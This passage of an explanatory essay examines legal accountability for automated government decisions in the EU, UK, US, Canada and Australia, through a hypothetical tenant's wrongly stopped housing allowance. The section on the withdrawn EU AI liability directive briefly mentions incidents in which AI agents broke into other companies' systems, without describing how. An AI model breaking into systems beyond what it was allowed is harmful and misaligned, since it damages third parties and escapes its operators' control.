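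The amendment also lets agencies reuse parts of their data protection assessments to meet Article 27, and it softens a training rule that already applied. Organisations previously had to make sure that staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures that support this understanding.

Article 86 belongs to a different chapter. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps the general starting date of August 2, 2026 for that chapter. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. Someone who demanded an explanation under Article 86 today would probably be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

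### Britain's version since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including the right in Article 22. The law firm Fieldfisher reproduces the old text in *Article 22*. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on February 5, 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

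Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. If the decision is also significant, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22B keeps something close to the old ban for sensitive data, such as health records. With Parliament's approval, a minister can declare by regulation that a particular kind of review does or does not count as meaningful. Since government departments run many of these systems, ministers will have an interest in counting more kinds of review as meaningful.

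The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these rules in March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. The reviewer has to do this in every case, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. These criteria require more than a signature, but they also set no minimum time for the review.

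The draft is less helpful about programs like Ruth's. It says a decision involves some evaluation of personal information, "not just applying a rule that a human has already set", and gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. Ruth's city could argue that its people made the decision when they chose 10 percent, and that the software only applied it. But the draft also says that designing a system does not count as human involvement, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. Ruth also needs a human because nobody thought about early wages when writing the rule. The Act contains no exclusion for applying preset rules, and courts need not follow the regulator's guidance.

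Police and intelligence services have looser rules. A police force may withhold the safeguards if it needs to, for example to protect an investigation, and the suspect may never know. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The rules would therefore not apply if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

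### The official who signs

The Article 22C safeguards do not apply when human involvement is meaningful. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an older duty still binds the official. It comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to replace them, partly because teachers were threatening not to help select pupils. He had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

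Huq would apply this to software. An official who relies heavily on a score should inquire into the facts of the case and into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The depth of the inquiry would depend on the power the official is using and how much he relies on the score. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly writes in *AI in local decision making* that a council may struggle to show it took reasonable steps if it cannot explain where its key data came from or how good they are.

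Courts apply the duty leniently, however. In 2014 campaigners argued that the government should have consulted more widely on where to rebury King Richard III. The High Court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an official relies on an AI system, information about the system becomes essential to a rational decision. In immigration law, a related field, *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case which suggests that the home secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants.

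Two Court of Appeal rulings support Huq's argument more than the Richard III case weakens it. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Home Office had refused permanent residence to migrants who declared one income to the tax authority and another to the Home Office, because it treated the mismatch as dishonesty. The court held that it should first have told them of its suspicion and let them explain. Ruth needed the same opportunity. In *Bridges* (2020), South Wales Police had used live facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer kept its training data secret. The police pointed out that an officer reviewed every match. The court accepted that this was a safeguard but held that, because people can also make mistakes, it did not meet the force's legal duty to consider equality.

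*Bridges* shows that a British court can examine what a public body knew about its system, even when a person reviewed the system's output. The ruling rests on equality law, so it does not establish that every official must investigate every model. Judicial review is also slow and limited. Ruth would have to apply promptly, and within three months at most. If she won, the court would usually cancel the decision and tell the agency to decide again, without awarding compensation.

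*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Yeung advised, calls British law on AI "patchy and confused". The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator, and objects that developers can pass liability to the less powerful organisations that use their systems. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has started a project on automated decisions in the public sector, according to Local Government Lawyer. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office.

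### The American memorandum

In the United States, the closest equivalent for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace one from 2024. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, report that the new version kept the requirements for human oversight, appeals and an inventory of AI uses, but dropped the requirements to tell people that an agency had used AI and to let them opt out. A person may therefore have a right to appeal a decision without knowing that the agency used AI in making it.

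The safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency using such a system must assess the system's impact, train its staff and offer an appeal, among other things. Each agency decides which of its systems qualify, and its chief AI officer can waive any requirement.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used this definition to keep several immigration tools out of the high-impact category, although the memorandum presumes that such tools belong in it. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), the department said it does not fully rely on the tools' outputs because a human always reviews them before acting. One of the tools is a border surveillance tower made by Anduril. It scans the landscape, judges whether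 a moving object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS says the tower "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect.

Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, answers that the agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. She also argues that nobody can unsee an output, and that officials base whatever they do afterwards partly on it.

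Her general argument is too broad. If any influence made an output a principal basis, the category would cover nearly every tool in government, including weather forecasts. Her point about the tower is stronger. Nobody would have gone to that spot without the alert, so the alert is a principal basis for sending an officer there. DHS could still say that sending an officer to look is a minor step and that the officer decides on any arrest. But the memorandum says "a" principal basis, not the only one, so a human's involvement does not by itself show that the alert isn't one. DHS would have to show what its officers know apart from the output and how often they act against it.

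People generally cannot sue to enforce an OMB memorandum, so outsiders have little chance of forcing an agency to comply. Agencies also complied poorly with earlier instructions. A review that Gaikwad and colleagues cite could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal requirements on AI. The memorandum does not cover states or cities either. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but its instructions expressly create no enforceable right.

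### A score confirmed in two minutes

Suppose a national agency takes over Ruth's housing allowance and replaces the 10 percent rule with a learned model. The model gives her a fraud score of 83, above the threshold of 80. Omar has two minutes to review the flag, and he sees her name and score but no pay dates. He confirms the flag, as he does with 98 out of 100, and her payments stop that night.

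| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Omar's role must not be, for the safeguards to apply | Strong enough to make the score unimportant | Meaningful | Such that the score is no longer a principal basis |
| Who can correct the agency if it gets this wrong | A regulator or a court | A regulator or a court | Probably nobody Ruth can turn to |
| What she can then demand | An explanation, and the safeguards in the law that authorises the system | Information, a chance to reply, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | An appeal, unless the agency has waived it |
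| What remains if the safeguards do not apply | The AI Act, from December 2027 at the earliest | Judicial review of the agency's inquiries | A constitutional right to a hearing, for some benefits |

In the EU, Ruth has a good case under the SCHUFA ruling because Omar hardly ever departs from the score, but she would need to prove this, and the agency holds the figures. In Britain, Omar fails the regulator's criteria because he did not consider the data behind the score. The draft guidance tells agencies to keep a record that would help her show this. But even if she wins, she gets a proper review only after the money has stopped, and Article 22C does not oblige the agency to keep paying in the meantime.

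The agency would do best for itself by improving Omar's review slightly. Suppose it gives him the file and ten minutes to read it, and he overrules one flag in eight. His involvement now looks meaningful, so a British agency no longer owes Ruth the safeguards, and a European one has a fair argument that its decisions do not draw strongly on the score. But ten minutes may be too short to phone her employer, so he might well confirm her score anyway. She would then be worse off in law than if he had never opened the file. Under these rules, human review replaces the right to contest a decision, although the experiments on overseers suggest that people need both.

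The EDPS suggests that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and provide effective oversight. This guidance is not a legal interpretation, and agencies would still have to judge how much reliance is too much. But the presumption would at least put the burden of proof on the agency, which has the figures.

The Constitution may protect an American claimant better than the memorandum does. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments to someone who depends on them, and that the decision must rest on the legal rules and the evidence presented at that hearing. A score alone would be weak evidence, even if Omar had spent a long time reviewing it. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to housing aid. But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976),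 the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. A hearing also helps only people who learn about it in time, and the undelivered MiDAS letters show that some do not.

### Whether there is a decision at all

Australian courts have had to consider whether a machine's output is a decision at all. In 2014 a tax official entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter to a taxpayer called Pintarich. The letter appeared to say that if he paid about A$839,000 by a certain date, he would not owe the rest of the interest on his debt. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then demanded the interest, saying that nobody had decided to waive it.

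In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The tax office's letter was not a decision because no official had reached the conclusion it expressed. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to the way governments now work, with automated systems increasingly producing results without any official going through such a process.

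The dissent seems the better guide for public agencies. On the majority's view, an agency can disown a letter that favours the recipient, however reasonably the recipient relied on it. A person who receives an unfavourable letter may be unable to challenge it, because Australia's main statute on judicial review lets people challenge "decisions". They could argue that a demand with no decision behind it has no legal force, but they would first have to understand that no decision had been made. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal took a different approach to a private company, rejecting Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case among those on responsibility for automated conduct.

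Many Australian statutes treat a computer's output as an official's decision. In social security law, that official is the head of the department. This gives claimants a decision to appeal against and an official who is answerable for it, but it did not prevent Robodebt. The statute assigned each decision to a person who had not considered the case, without requiring anyone to consider it.

After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended a single legal framework for automation in government, with plain-language notice, a clear way to seek review, published rules and algorithms that experts can examine, and a body to audit the systems. The government accepted this in principle and began consulting on it in November 2024. A narrower change, which takes effect on December 10, 2026, will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy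 policies when they use computer programs to make significant decisions about people, or to do something substantially and directly related to making them. That wording covers Omar's two-minute check, but few claimants read privacy policies.

Anyone who does find out and complains may have to wait. Janina Boughey points out in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

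### Canada's graded scheme

Canada's federal government bases its requirements on the stakes of the decision. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of a human decision-maker, including programs that follow written rules. Neither Omar's approval nor the simplicity of Ruth's original program would exempt a system from the directive.

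Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called an algorithmic impact assessment and publishes the result. The answers place the system on one of four levels, based on how serious its effects are and how easily the department could reverse them. At levels I and II, which cover little or moderate impact, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at specified points, and a human must make the final decision. From level II upwards, the department must give anyone who is refused a benefit a meaningful explanation with the decision, whether or not an official was involved. It must also tell people how to challenge the result. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior official, is normally responsible for meeting these requirements.

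This is a better design than a single test of human involvement, because the agency cannot avoid explaining its decision by adding a reviewer. But the system's level depends on how the department fills in the questionnaire. If the department regarded a month without a housing allowance as a moderate harm that it could soon reverse, the system would be at level II and no person would have to check Ruth's case. If it considered the risk of eviction, the system might be at level III and a person would have to make the decision, though that person might spend only two minutes on it.

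The directive exempts national security systems and does not bind provinces or cities. It is an internal policy, so a claimant cannot normally sue a department just for breaking it. A study that Gaikwad and colleagues cite describes Canada's federal register of AI systems as giving the public visibility but no way to contest anything. An assistant deputy minister who ignores the directive answers to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued it, not to the tenant.

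## Ways of assigning responsibility in advance

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making at least settles which official is in charge before a system goes into use. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, people had to look for someone to hold responsible after the harm was done, when many were already in debt. A legislature can decide in advance who pays when an automated decision is wrong, and an agency can decide who has to test the system, explain it and correct its mistakes.

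### Four legal models

Yeung outlines four ways the law can assign responsibility for harm, taken from the English-speaking legal systems she knows best. The four models differ in how they balance one person's freedom to act against another's security, and she thinks it is a mistake to expect any one of them to be fair for every kind of harm.

Suppose Ruth's city has restored her allowance but refuses to pay the $40 late fee that her landlord charged.

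| Model | Who pays the $40 | What Ruth must prove | What it encourages | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who knowingly did wrong | That this person acted freely and knew the relevant facts | Avoiding deliberate wrongs | Every case without a culprit |
| Negligence | The city or the vendor, if careless | That the harm was foreseeable and that reasonable care would have prevented it | Reasonable precautions | Unforeseeable harm, and carelessness she cannot prove |
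| Strict responsibility | The city | That the decision was wrong and caused the fee | Preventing errors when that costs less than paying for them | Why it happened and who was to blame |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer or a fund | That the program caused her loss | Little, unless premiums rise with errors | Who was to blame and who must fix the program |

The culpability model is the core of criminal law, so it mainly leads to punishment, though a court may also order an offender to compensate the victim. Under this model, a manager who launched the program despite reading a pilot report about early December wages would be responsible, but one who never ordered a pilot would not. This gives officials a reason not to look for problems.

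That reason does not apply to negligence, which does not require actual knowledge. Yeung cites the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who argues that people must take reasonable care to discover the facts before they act. But a court then needs a standard of care. For self-driving cars, Yeung asks whether the right comparison is with a reasonable human driver or with a manufacturer's product. Ruth's program compares badly with a caseworker who would have noticed two pay dates in one month. The vendor would rather compare total errors, and the program might make fewer than the caseworkers did. English courts are also reluctant to let people sue a public body whose carelessness cost them only money, so Ruth might lose before the court considered the standard of care.

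Strict responsibility avoids that argument. The law often applies it to dangerous activities, such as running a nuclear plant, because whoever runs the plant creates the risk and profits from it. A city that automates its housing office similarly creates the risk of wrong letters and keeps the savings.

Strict responsibility prevents more errors when more people claim compensation. If the same fault cost 4,000 tenants $40 each, the total would be $160,000. Suppose the city could have found the fault with a $20,000 test of the program on a December payroll file. A city that expected to pay every tenant would run the test. If it expected only one tenant in ten to claim, it would expect to pay $16,000 and save $4,000 by skipping the test. The city should therefore have to pay everyone in Ruth's position without waiting for claims, and the money should come from the housing department's own budget.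 Michigan's agency did not have to fund its $20 million settlement, so it had much less reason to be careful.

Compulsory insurance helps most when the responsible firm has gone bankrupt or nobody can identify it. Yeung describes a fund that might be paid for by technology companies and run by an independent authority. Faure and Li (2022) note that a European Parliament resolution favoured compulsory insurance for the operators of some high-risk AI systems. Cities seldom disappear, so insurance would help people with claims against a small vendor more than people with claims against Ruth's city. It could even weaken the city's incentive to take care, because a careless agency that pays the same premium as a careful one saves nothing by improving. An insurer could base premiums on results, but only if agencies measured how many honest people they cut off.

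When a benefit is wrongly stopped, holding the public body strictly responsible seems the best of the four approaches. The city chose the system, can inspect its own errors and can spread the cost. But Ruth would still have no explanation, and the program might make the same error next December.

### What the new European directive covers

The European Union has imposed strict responsibility for defective products since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the old rules and, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. It also covers hand-coded programs, which the AI Act excludes.

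Matthias thought it unfair to hold manufacturers liable for machines whose behaviour they could not predict. Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable if that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defence for some products.

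Claimants have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, claimants only have to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. They do not have to explain how an AI system works to qualify for this help.

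Ruth could not recover her $40 under the directive, which compensates only for death or injury, damage to property, and loss of data that people do not use for work. It expressly excludes claims for pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy, which are the usual harms of automated public decisions. A late fee is pure economic loss, and so is the missing allowance.

The definition of a defect also weakens her case. Yeung points out that "defective" is ambiguous. One could argue that the Uber car that killed a pedestrian was not defective because it worked as its developers had intended, or that it was defective because it was unfit for its purpose. The directive resolves the ambiguity by defining a defect as a lack of the safety the public is entitled to expect, not as unfitness for use. A program that wrongly stops an allowance is plainly unfit for use, but a court might not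 regard it as unsafe.

A tenant whose health suffers has a better chance of compensation. Injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a tenant who became clinically depressed after losing her allowance might claim lost earnings and treatment costs from the vendor. She would still have to persuade a court that benefits software can be unsafe in the sense the law requires.

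She would have more trouble suing a city that wrote its own program. The directive covers those who develop a product for their own use, but only if they put it into service "in the course of a commercial activity". A vendor that supplies software for a publicly funded service clearly meets that condition, but it is doubtful whether a city deciding allowances does. So the directive may in rare cases make the company whose software made a public decision liable, but it does not make the public body answer for the decision itself.

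Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that countries cannot fill these gaps by making the directive's rules stricter. They can still use other kinds of liability, so a parliament could pass a separate law making agencies strictly liable for wrongly stopped payments. Data protection law also lets people claim compensation for unlawful use of their data, which might help Ruth more than product law would.

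Even the directive's limited protection may arrive unevenly, because each country has to write it into national law by December 9. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, five days before that deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament. Programs already on the market stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

### The directive that Brussels withdrew

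In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims against those at fault for harm caused by AI. It might have helped with losses that the product rules exclude. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of job applicants who suffer discrimination by an AI recruitment tool. The directive would probably not have helped Ruth, because it covered only AI systems and her program was hand-coded.

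The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes the Commission's reason, that there was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The formal notice appeared in October 2025.

The European Parliament debated the withdrawn directive again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted it back, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal. Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives injured people no right to compensation.

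The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Her comparison fits the incidents behind the debate, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, better than it fits automated government, where the harm may be a stopped allowance. A study summarised by the law firm DDG recommends strict liability for high-risk AI. For a claimant like Ruth, the type of liability would matter less than whether lost money legally counted as damage.

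### Approval before launch

Liability applies only after someone has suffered a loss. Green proposes a two-stage process that agencies would have to complete before using an algorithm. First, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves its officials' decisions and that any human oversight it promises works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is badly suited to the task or cannot be trusted, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. Second, the agency must publish the justification, and a democratic body must review and approve it before the system is used.

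In Ruth's city, the housing department would have to estimate how many honest tenants the 10 percent margin would cut off, and test whether Omar catches errors in the two minutes it gives him. The councillors would then vote on those figures, so they could no longer say they had only approved a budget, and the engineer would no longer be choosing the margin for them.

Some American cities already use a similar procedure for surveillance technology. Seattle's 2017 ordinance requires departments to describe a technology in detail, consult the public and get the council's approval. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) examined this ordinance and laws in five other cities. It found several notable cases in which city employees had not recognised that a technology they were describing relied on algorithms, which can prevent a council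 from questioning those algorithms. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), only a few US states have any such process for AI in general, and too many leaders ask how to use AI before asking whether to use it.

Approval is also a weak safeguard if the information behind it is wrong. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt based on a misleading proposal, so someone outside the department should check the evidence before the vote. A vote also does not protect unpopular groups. The Dutch parliament pressed for the harsh treatment of parents that it later condemned. Green's rule that a system must not violate fundamental rights is meant for such cases, but a court may have to enforce it against the majority.

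Green's first stage would be useful even without the second, because it puts the burden of proof on the agency. At present, agencies rarely have to show that a system works well before they use it, and claimants usually have to discover its faults themselves.

### Impact assessments and registers

An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system might harm, how badly and what the agency will do about it. It also affects who can be held responsible afterwards. An assessment that mentions irregular pay dates makes it hard for the city to claim that nobody foresaw Ruth's case. Officials may therefore prefer to write a vague one.

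Evidence from New York City suggests that duties of this kind can fail if organisations decide for themselves whether they are covered. The city requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer may conclude that its tool has too little influence on hiring for the law to apply. Most of these employers were private, but Canadian departments also assess their own systems, and US agencies decide which of theirs are "high-impact".

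People have to know that a system exists before they can challenge it, and a public register lets them find out. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024. That November, the Guardian reported that no department had added an entry since the register became compulsory. The Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons counted 33 entries in January 2025, far fewer than the number of systems the government was using.

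General AI laws have a similar problem. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of the cases where a country had an active framework, and only 28 of the 135 countries had independent oversight bodies. Compliance is likely to stay poor where nobody outside the agency checks for missing entries. One remedy would be to invalidate decisions made by unregistered systems, which would give agencies their own reason to register them.

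Ruth would learn little from an entry that only names the program, since she may already have guessed that a program stopped her money. The entry should also give the rule or threshold, the latest error rates, the vendor, and the official who can correct a mistake.

### Contract terms

A city can also use its contract to keep powers it would otherwise lose to the vendor. Ruth's city would need the right to read the code, keep the logs and show both to a court. To limit vendor lock-in, it should agree in advance on the price of changing the margin. The vendor should also have to report errors it finds while working for other cities.

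An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the city pays 4,000 tenants $40 each and the vendor caused half the damage, the contract might let the city recover $80,000 from the vendor. Vendors usually respond by capping the amount or raising the price. A city that insists on a full indemnity may get bids only from large companies.

An indemnity from the vendor protects the city, but it helps Ruth only if the city pays her first. If the vendor promised to cover every mistake, the city might also take less care. It is better for the city to owe Ruth the money outright and recover from the vendor only the share of the loss that the vendor caused. The product liability directive already follows this approach for harm within its scope. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, and when several firms are liable, each owes that person the full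 amount, whatever they agree among themselves.

Model clauses that the European Commission supports for public purchases of AI provide for documentation and audits, but leave liability for the parties to negotiate. Their effect depends on whether the buyer uses them. Some of the agencies that Brauneis and Goodman contacted had never obtained the vendor's documents. CMS could credibly threaten to withhold Innovaccer's payment because CMS has specialists and a great deal of money to withhold, while a small city with one procurement officer has neither.

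### Representatives for the people affected

Tenants rarely have a say in these contracts or assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes including people like them, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with patients. During the AIDS epidemic, patients pressed the FDA to consider their experience. It now recruits and trains patients to advise on matters such as how to design a drug trial and what to measure in it. Under the proposal, the agency that handles much federal purchasing would try the same with people subject to AI decisions, and the national standards institute would involve them in writing standards.

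Someone who has worked as a cleaner could have told the city about early wages at the first meeting. She would also know that tenants move often and may not receive a letter in time. The vendor and the councillors are unlikely to have this practical knowledge.

The proposal is for a pilot, so its effect on AI systems is still unknown. The memo warns of "participation washing", in which officials consult people for show. Allegheny County's community meetings about its family score raised the same doubt. To prevent this, an agency could pay the representatives, let them see the error rates and require a written answer to each objection. It should not treat their agreement as everyone else's consent, and Ruth would still need her own right to complain.

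### Making the machine liable

A law could also make the AI system itself the defendant. In 2016 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Yeung records that a study for the Parliament firmly opposed the idea. By 2020 the Parliament had changed direction and stated in its resolution on AI liability that AI systems have no legal personality.

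*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo and colleagues, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. On this view, an AI system could be sued without having the right to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious.

Leibo and colleagues base their approach on maritime law. When a ship causes damage, its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so a court can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it does harm, a court could seize its money or shut down its software.

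That approach is sensible when the responsible party is dead or abroad, but public bodies such as Ruth's city do not have that problem. If the program became the defendant, its money would have to come from the city or the vendor. Suppose the vendor gave it a fund of $50,000. If 4,000 tenants had each lost $40, the fund would pay each of them $12.50, and they would bear the remaining $27.50 unless the law also kept the vendor liable. Seizing a ship, by contrast, does not free its owner from personal liability. A seized ship can also be sold, while a vendor can keep another copy of seized software, and shutting down a benefits program could stop everyone else's payments.

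On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. Legal personhood does not always have this effect, since companies are legal persons and courts can still punish their directors. But people also set up companies to limit what they can lose, and a vendor could use an AI system's personhood in the same way. Personhood might be worth considering for agents that have no owner, provided that it adds a defendant without replacing an existing one. For systems that exercise public power, it would be better to prohibit them from running without an owner.

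### A named official, or a scapegoat

An agency can name one official who answers for a system from the day it launches. People affected by its decisions would then know whom to write to, and the council would know whom to summon. The danger is that an official with no control over the system would become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they could not prevent.

Since 2016, British banks have had to record which senior manager is responsible for each important function, and regulators can punish a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many people could not reach their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, a banking regulator, fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He was responsible for outsourcing and had failed to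 make sure that TSB properly supervised the contractor behind the move.

The case shows that a regulator can still hold someone responsible when a contractor is involved. The failure happened even though Abarca had been named as responsible, so the case does not show that naming him made the bank more careful. He was not an obvious scapegoat, because he had held a senior post with power over the contract and the regulator had to prove what he had failed to do. The regulator had also fined the bank.

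To be in a comparable position, the official responsible for Ruth's program would need:

- authority to refuse the launch and to stop the program without asking anyone
- access to the code, the logs, the contract and all complaints
- staff to test the program, and money to repay tenants before they sue
- a direct line to the council that the head of housing cannot block
- protection from dismissal for using any of these powers

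If the city refused the official the staff to test the program, whoever refused is to blame for the missing test. She would still owe the council an explanation, but she should not have to pay tenants with her own money. No official could afford to, and fear of ruin would give her a reason to hide mistakes.

An official responsible for an automated system needs a way to pass responsibility upwards. In British central government, a department's most senior official must ask the minister for a written direction if the minister insists on spending that the official considers improper or poor value. The minister then takes responsibility, and the department normally publishes the direction. A similar rule for automated systems would have been useful in the Netherlands, where Sandra Palmen's memo on compensating families did not reach parliament for over three years. If she could have demanded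 a written direction, her superiors would have had to either compensate the families or sign an order not to.

Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department behind Australia's Robodebt scheme, had more authority than any official on such a list, yet the Royal Commission found that she had stayed silent about a misleading proposal. The named official therefore needs duties as well as power. She should have to send legal warnings to the council within a fixed time, including draft advice that her own lawyers are reluctant to finish, and an independent auditor should be able to check that she does. If she then hid a warning, she would have little reason to claim that she was being blamed unfairly.

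Responsibility must also pass to each new holder of the post. Automated systems often run for longer than officials stay in one job, and a successor can truthfully say that she never approved the system. The city could require each new official to review the program within three months and either sign for it or switch it off. If the post is vacant when that deadline passes, the program should stop sending letters until someone fills it.
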